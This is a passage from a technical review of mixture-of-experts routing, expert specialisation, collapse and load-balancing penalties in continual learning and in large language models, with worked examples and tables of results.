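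The benefit also depended on the type of recurrent unit. With gated units, which can already control how long they keep information, the module only reduced the time to reach half of the highest level from 163 epochs to 142 on the matching task and from 189 to 163 on the other. Comparisons of modular and ordinary networks should therefore use the strongest ordinary network available, because otherwise the modules may help only by making up for a weakness in the units.

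### Deciding who assigns tasks to modules

An experimenter who adds modules can either assign tasks to them or let training do it. If the experimenter sends each task's inputs to a different module, the experiment can measure how much separation reduces forgetting and transfer, but it can't show that alternating training produces separation. In Korte and colleagues' routed network, for example, activity is already completely divided by task before the first training step.

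If training determines what each module does, it must also push the modules to take on different work. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that penalising connections between predefined groups of units reduced accuracy and left the groups without meaningful roles. The groups did specialise when they competed for inputs. One part of the training objective concentrated each input on a few groups, and another favoured using different groups for different inputs. A learned router can do a similar job.

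Three arrangements of the same two modules would separate the effect of the assignment from the effect of having modules:

| Inputs to each module | What assigns the tasks | What the arrangement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own task's inputs | The experimenter | How much full separation helps |
| Half of each task's inputs | Nothing, since both modules must serve both tasks | Whether a division that ignores the tasks helps too |
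| All inputs | Training | Whether the modules specialise by themselves |

The middle arrangement works only when the inputs are distinct items, as the plants are. If it prevents forgetting as well as the first does, the benefit comes simply from dividing the network, and matching the division to the tasks adds nothing.

The third arrangement is the one to use for testing alternation, by training one set of networks on alternating tasks and another on mixed tasks. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that specialisation is most likely when neither module is large enough to learn both tasks alone. The output layer needs the same care as the inputs, because it can also assign each task to a module. If each module has its own output and the experimenter reads only the one for the current task, the loss on task A trains only A's module, unless connections between the modules carry the gradient across.

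## Using a router to assign tasks to experts

When every module receives all the inputs, training has to determine which module learns what. A mixture-of-experts layer uses a router for this, trained by gradient descent alongside the experts. The router computes new gate values from each input, whereas the fast gates in Sandbrink and colleagues' model changed only in response to errors.

### How the layer works

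For each input *x*, the router gives every expert a score *s* by multiplying *x* by a table of weights. It then converts the scores to shares that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs in those proportions:

*g*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) Eᵢ(*x*)

Here Eᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Large models run only the few experts with the highest shares, which saves computation.

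When the router skips an expert, that expert gets no gradient from the input. So if the ship and aeroplane tasks used different experts, training on one task couldn't overwrite the other's experts. But the router needs a task cue to separate the tasks this way, because without one it sends a picture of a ship to the same experts in both tasks.

### Why small differences between experts grow

The obvious way to train the layer is to compare the blended output with the correct answer. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, pointed out that this makes the experts cooperate. Each one learns to correct whatever error the others leave, so many experts end up contributing to every example. To make the experts compete, they used a different error function:

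E = −ln Σ *p*ᵢ e^(−(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²/2)

Here *d* is the correct output, *o*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share the router gives it. Gradient descent moves each expert towards *d* in proportion to its own error multiplied by

*h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ e^(−(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²/2) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ e^(−(*d* − *o*ⱼ)²/2)

The expert with the smallest error gets the largest *h*, unless the router strongly prefers another one. Suppose the correct output is 2, the experts output 0.5 and 0, and the router gives each a share of ½. The size of each expert's gradient depends on the error function:

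| Error function | Expert 1 (outputs 0.5) | Expert 2 (outputs 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blended output | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Average of the experts' separate errors | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Competitive error | 1.06 | 0.59 |

Only the competitive error moves the better expert faster. With a learning rate of 0.5, the outputs after one step are 1.03 and 0.29, and expert 1's *h* rises from 0.71 to 0.77. After two steps, the outputs are 1.40 and 0.49, and *h* is 0.80. The router's share for expert 1 also grows from 0.50 to 0.60, because the gradient raises an expert's score whenever its *h* is larger than its *p*.

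If this example keeps repeating, the gap between the experts shrinks, because expert 2's output also approaches 2 and comes within 0.1 of it after about 30 steps. Suppose training switches to a second task that requires an output of −2, and the router doesn't yet prefer either expert for it. If the switch comes after five steps, expert 2's *h* on the new task is 0.97, because its output is still well below expert 1's. If the switch comes after 30 steps, its *h* is only about 0.60. A long first block can therefore make it harder for the experts to divide the tasks.

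Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels, which formed two easily confused pairs. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary between sounds. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Then some began to receive more error from one pair than the other, and the experts separated. Networks with four or eight experts reached the target error in about 1,100 epochs, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size. Both kinds of network classified vowels from new speakers equally well.

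Every update used all the training examples, so this specialisation came from competition under mixed training.

### Collapse and spreading

In all of those vowel simulations, the router ended up using only two or three experts. That did no harm on such a small problem, but in a large network the same process can leave most experts unused, a failure called collapse. An expert that the router often chooses gets more training, improves, and becomes a better choice. If the layer skips the others, they get no gradient and can't improve.

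To keep the router from overusing some experts, training usually includes a penalty for uneven use. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper on very large mixture-of-experts layers, the penalty grows with the variation in the number of examples each expert receives.

A router can use all its experts equally without any of them specialising. This would happen if it chose experts at random, because every expert would then learn a little of every task. Removing any one expert would worsen performance on all the tasks. An experimenter therefore needs to know both how much the router uses each expert overall and which tasks it uses each one for.

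Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured both in about 20,000 small models. In the simplest problems, the network received two inputs and a cue for one of up to 32 rules, each of which combined the inputs in different proportions. The modular networks had exactly one module per rule, so a perfect division was possible. The researchers compared four designs:

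- a single network without modules
- modules weighted according to the inputs and the cue
- modules weighted according to the cue alone
- modules assigned to rules by the researchers

The assigned modules usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The modules that learned their own assignments showed both collapse and poor specialisation, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. Basing the assignment on the cue alone helped somewhat, but the division was still far from perfect. Networks with learned assignments generally outperformed the single network, but often only slightly, and with few rules the single network sometimes did better.

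The order of training can't explain the shortfall, because Mittal and colleagues drew the rules at random throughout. Part of the shortfall might be because they blended the modules' outputs before calculating the error, which Jacobs and colleagues had found encourages the modules to cooperate. They also didn't use a load-balancing penalty or tune the training settings for each design. The results show that a cue and enough modules don't guarantee specialisation, but a better training procedure might bring the modules closer to it.

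### When tasks arrive one at a time

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, worked out when a router can assign tasks that arrive in sequence. In each round, one of *N* linear regression tasks arrives at random, and the router sends all of the task's data to one of *M* experts. That expert's weights then move to the nearest values that solve the task, as in Evron and colleagues' model. The router doesn't receive the task's identity, but one example in each dataset contains a task-specific pattern that serves as a cue.

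The router's training uses two penalties. The first is for choosing an expert that had to change a lot, which encourages the router to send a task to an expert that already suits it. The second is for using the experts unevenly, counted over all the rounds so far.

Each expert settles on a single task after an exploration period proportional to *M*, provided the number of experts is at least a constant times *N* ln *N*. For six tasks, that is about 11 experts if the constant is 1. If there are more tasks than experts, the experts can divide groups of similar tasks between them, and the number of experts needed then depends on the number of groups.

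The router then has to stop learning. Once the experts no longer change, the penalty for changing them is zero, so the pressure for even use is all that remains, and it gradually makes the experts' scores more alike. The router also adds random noise to the scores to encourage exploration. If σ₀ describes how much the tasks differ, the important quantities have these sizes, leaving out constant factors:

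| Quantity | Size | Value if σ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between experts for different tasks, when they have separated | σ₀^0.75 | 0.18 |
| Noise added to the scores | σ₀^1.25 | 0.06 |
| The same gap after further training of the router | σ₀^1.75 | 0.02 |

Noise of 0.06 can easily reverse a gap of 0.02, but not one of 0.18. When the gap reverses, the router starts sending tasks to the wrong experts, which overwrites what they have learned.

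If the router stops updating in time and there are more experts than tasks, later rounds cause no further forgetting. Li and colleagues measure forgetting as an average over all past rounds, so after an exploration period of *T* rounds, the average at round *t* is (*T* − 1)/(*t* − 1) times its value at round *T*. If exploration takes 200 rounds, average forgetting at round 2,000 is about a tenth of what it was at round 200. The average falls because the later rounds add nothing to the total, not because the network recovers what it forgot during exploration.

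In a simulation with six tasks and 2,000 rounds, forgetting fell almost to zero when the router stopped learning, but kept fluctuating when the router continued to learn. Increasing the number of experts from 10 to 20 only delayed the drop in forgetting. Using several experts and stopping the router's learning also helped in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 images.

These tasks came back repeatedly, so this is a form of alternating training. But the result doesn't show that alternation caused the specialisation, because Li and colleagues designed the router's penalty to reward specialisation and didn't compare the result with mixed training.

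*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) analyses a different training procedure, on data that contain several hidden groups. As in Jacobs and colleagues' networks, specialisation grows out of small initial differences. Some units start out slightly better suited to one group by chance, and early training strengthens that advantage. The router then learns which experts suit which group. Finally, each expert restarts from new weights and learns without interference from the other groups.

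The router can also forget. *MoB* (2025) describes how training on a second task can change the router so much that it no longer sends the first task to the right expert. *SAME* (2026) isolated this effect by freezing the experts and the internal representations from the first task. The router's choices still drifted, and accuracy on that task fell by up to 2.1%. Experimenters who see forgetting in a mixture-of-experts model should therefore restore the old router before concluding that the experts lost anything.

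The problem may be smaller in large language models. *Continual Pre-training of MoEs* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) tested whether routers make forgetting worse when a trained model moves to new data. The models, which had two billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), were surprisingly robust to the change, even when old data wasn't replayed. This may be because text from different sources has a lot in common, while artificial tasks can require completely different answers.

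Other methods avoid the problem by building in more of the division between experts. *LEGO* adds new experts for a new domain, steers that domain's tokens towards them and limits changes to the old experts. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a method that creates one expert for every task, so these experts are separate by design, like the hand-routed modules in the previous section.

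### What experts in language models specialise in

In a language model, the router usually chooses experts separately for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer. A page of code and a page of medical advice could therefore use different experts for some tokens and the same experts for others, such as commas.

Several studies from 2026 found that experts don't neatly divide subjects between them. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that the division among experts follows differences already present in the model's internal activity. The router only multiplies that activity by a table of weights, so tokens with similar activity get similar scores. They confirmed this relationship in five models. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a small group of experts received most of the routing whatever the subject.

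According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), many experts in late layers specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in mathematical notation, whatever the subject of the text.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that a typical expert handles many unrelated things. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, to identify the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. It then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in one model and 10.8 in another, compared with about 16.6 for 20 random features.

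Lasy and colleagues compare these numbers with 1, the number of groups they would expect for an expert in one subject. This standard is strict, because a medical expert might use features for anatomy, drugs and hospitals that belong to different groups. But the averages are closer to 16.6 than to 1, so each expert has only a loose theme.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the division between subjects inside the experts. They scored every unit by its activity, the share the router gave its expert and the size of its outgoing weights. In each of six models, they selected the top 6.25% of units for each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these units, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selections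 would share about 6%.

Depending on the model, 13% to 23% of the experts held most of the units that were important for just one kind of text. The router sent more of that text to these experts, but they also processed other kinds. A model can therefore separate kinds of text better than its division into experts does, and a test that removes whole experts could miss this separation.

Some of that separation came from the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary passages shared only 35% of their important units on average, even when the content category or language was the same. A fair comparison of two subjects therefore requires text in the same format.

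A token's path through the experts in several layers may also be more informative than any one expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that a colon passes through different sequences of experts when it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in computer code. Someone who tested only one layer could conclude that the model treats all colons alike.

### Why the contents of a batch matter

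The penalty that prevents collapse can also prevent experts from specialising in a subject. A common version is

penalty = *n* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average share the router gives it. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. Code goes equally to experts 1 and 2, and prose goes equally to experts 3 and 4. In a batch that is half code and half prose, every *f* is ¼. If the router is confident, every *P* is also ¼, and the penalty has its lowest value, 1.

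If the batch contains only code, *f* and *P* are ½ for each of two experts and zero for the others, so the penalty is 2. The router can lower it only by sending some of the code to the prose experts.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, noticed that this happens in ordinary training. Large models split each batch across many processors, and each processor usually calculates the penalty on its own few sequences, which often come from a single subject. The researchers instead combined the counts from many processors before calculating the penalty. This improved both perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions:

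| Total weights and training tokens | Sequences per penalty | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 |

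The experts also became more specialised. When the penalty was calculated on a few sequences, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in the code or mathematics text. When it was calculated from the combined counts, many experts handled over 20% of the tokens in the mathematics text. The router most often chose similar experts for the three kinds of Chinese text, and these hardly overlapped with the ones it chose for code. Qiu and colleagues measured only how often the router chose each expert, so these figures don't show what removing an expert would do.

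A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of how evenly the router uses the experts, and this could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers calculated the penalty on a small number of tokens drawn at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch, so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

The timing of the change also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps on the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 when the penalty was calculated on two sequences and 7.199 when it was calculated on 512. Changing from 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps lowered perplexity only to 7.283, and later changes helped less. Changing from 512 to 2 halfway through raised it to 7.373, removing nearly all the benefit.

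When a mixture-of-experts model trains in single-task blocks, every batch in a block contains the same task. The penalty therefore pushes the router to spread that task over all the experts, even if it combines the counts from the whole batch, and then does the same to the next task. Mixed training doesn't have this problem if the penalty covers the whole batch. If a mixed network forms an expert for each task and an alternating one doesn't, the cause may be the penalty rather than the order in which the network learned the tasks.

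Calculating *f* over whole cycles of the tasks is better than removing the penalty, which would risk collapse. With two tasks in blocks of 1,000 steps, any 2,000 consecutive steps contain 1,000 of each. If each task has its own half of the experts and uses them evenly, every expert then has the same *f*, and the penalty doesn't push the router in any direction. The experimenter should use the same period for the mixed network, and turn the penalty on only after both networks have trained on both tasks.

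*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts, so a good division between experts is easy to define. It compares the learned router with a reference router that assigns tokens by language, except for digits and punctuation, which occur in every language and can go to any expert.

### Models whose experts work in small groups

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a language model so that a user could keep only the experts needed for one subject. The model, also called EMO, has 14 billion weights. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token. During training, the router averages its shares over a whole document and uses the average to pick a pool of experts. Every token in the document must then use experts from that pool.

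The pool size varies randomly between documents. With a fixed size of 32, the model worked well with 32 experts but less well with other numbers. Training was also unstable when the load-balancing penalty covered only a few documents, because the penalty spread each document over many experts while the pool restricted it to a few.

Wang, Bhagia and Min compared EMO with a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the same trillion tokens. With all their experts, the two scored 42.8 and 42.4 on MMLU, and 12.0 and 13.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then used a few examples from each subject to choose which experts to keep, and deleted the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on subject-specific exam questions:

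| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 12.5% | about 3 | about 15 |

The choice of experts mattered. When the researchers kept random experts instead, performance quickly fell to chance as they kept fewer. The small groups also did badly on a category of miscellaneous questions, as one would expect if each group contained only part of the model's knowledge.

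The standard model apparently also calculated its load-balancing penalty over large batches. If so, a varied batch allows experts to specialise by subject but doesn't make them separable. Tokens that used similar experts in the standard model shared grammatical features, such as being prepositions, while those in EMO came from texts on similar topics, such as health or politics.

This separation came from the restriction on the router and from the boundaries between documents, which indicate that neighbouring tokens probably belong to the same subject. Alternation didn't produce it, because EMO's training didn't present subjects in repeated blocks. The researchers didn't label the subjects either. In FlexOlmo and BTX, two earlier methods that Wang, Bhagia and Min describe, the separation comes from data labels, because researchers divide the training data by subject, train experts on each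 part and then combine them.

The restriction worked best when it applied from the start. After the standard model had trained on a trillion tokens, the researchers trained it with document pools for another 50 billion. With 32 experts kept, it scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO. With eight kept, the scores were 32.1 and 36.1. Adding the restriction late can therefore produce some separation, but it doesn't fully reorganise a model that has already learned to spread its subjects across experts.

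EMO's results show that a small group of experts can answer questions on its own subject without most of the others. The removal test also requires that the rest of the model can still answer questions on other subjects after that group is deleted, and EMO's results don't show this. Two groups could share several essential experts and each answer questions on its own subject when most other experts are removed, but deleting either group would then damage performance on the other's subject.

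The researchers trained 32 of EMO's experts further, separately from the rest, and put them back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the 32 experts on their own. To show that the group is separable, an experimenter would also have to measure the full model's performance on unrelated subjects before and after the retrained experts are put back.
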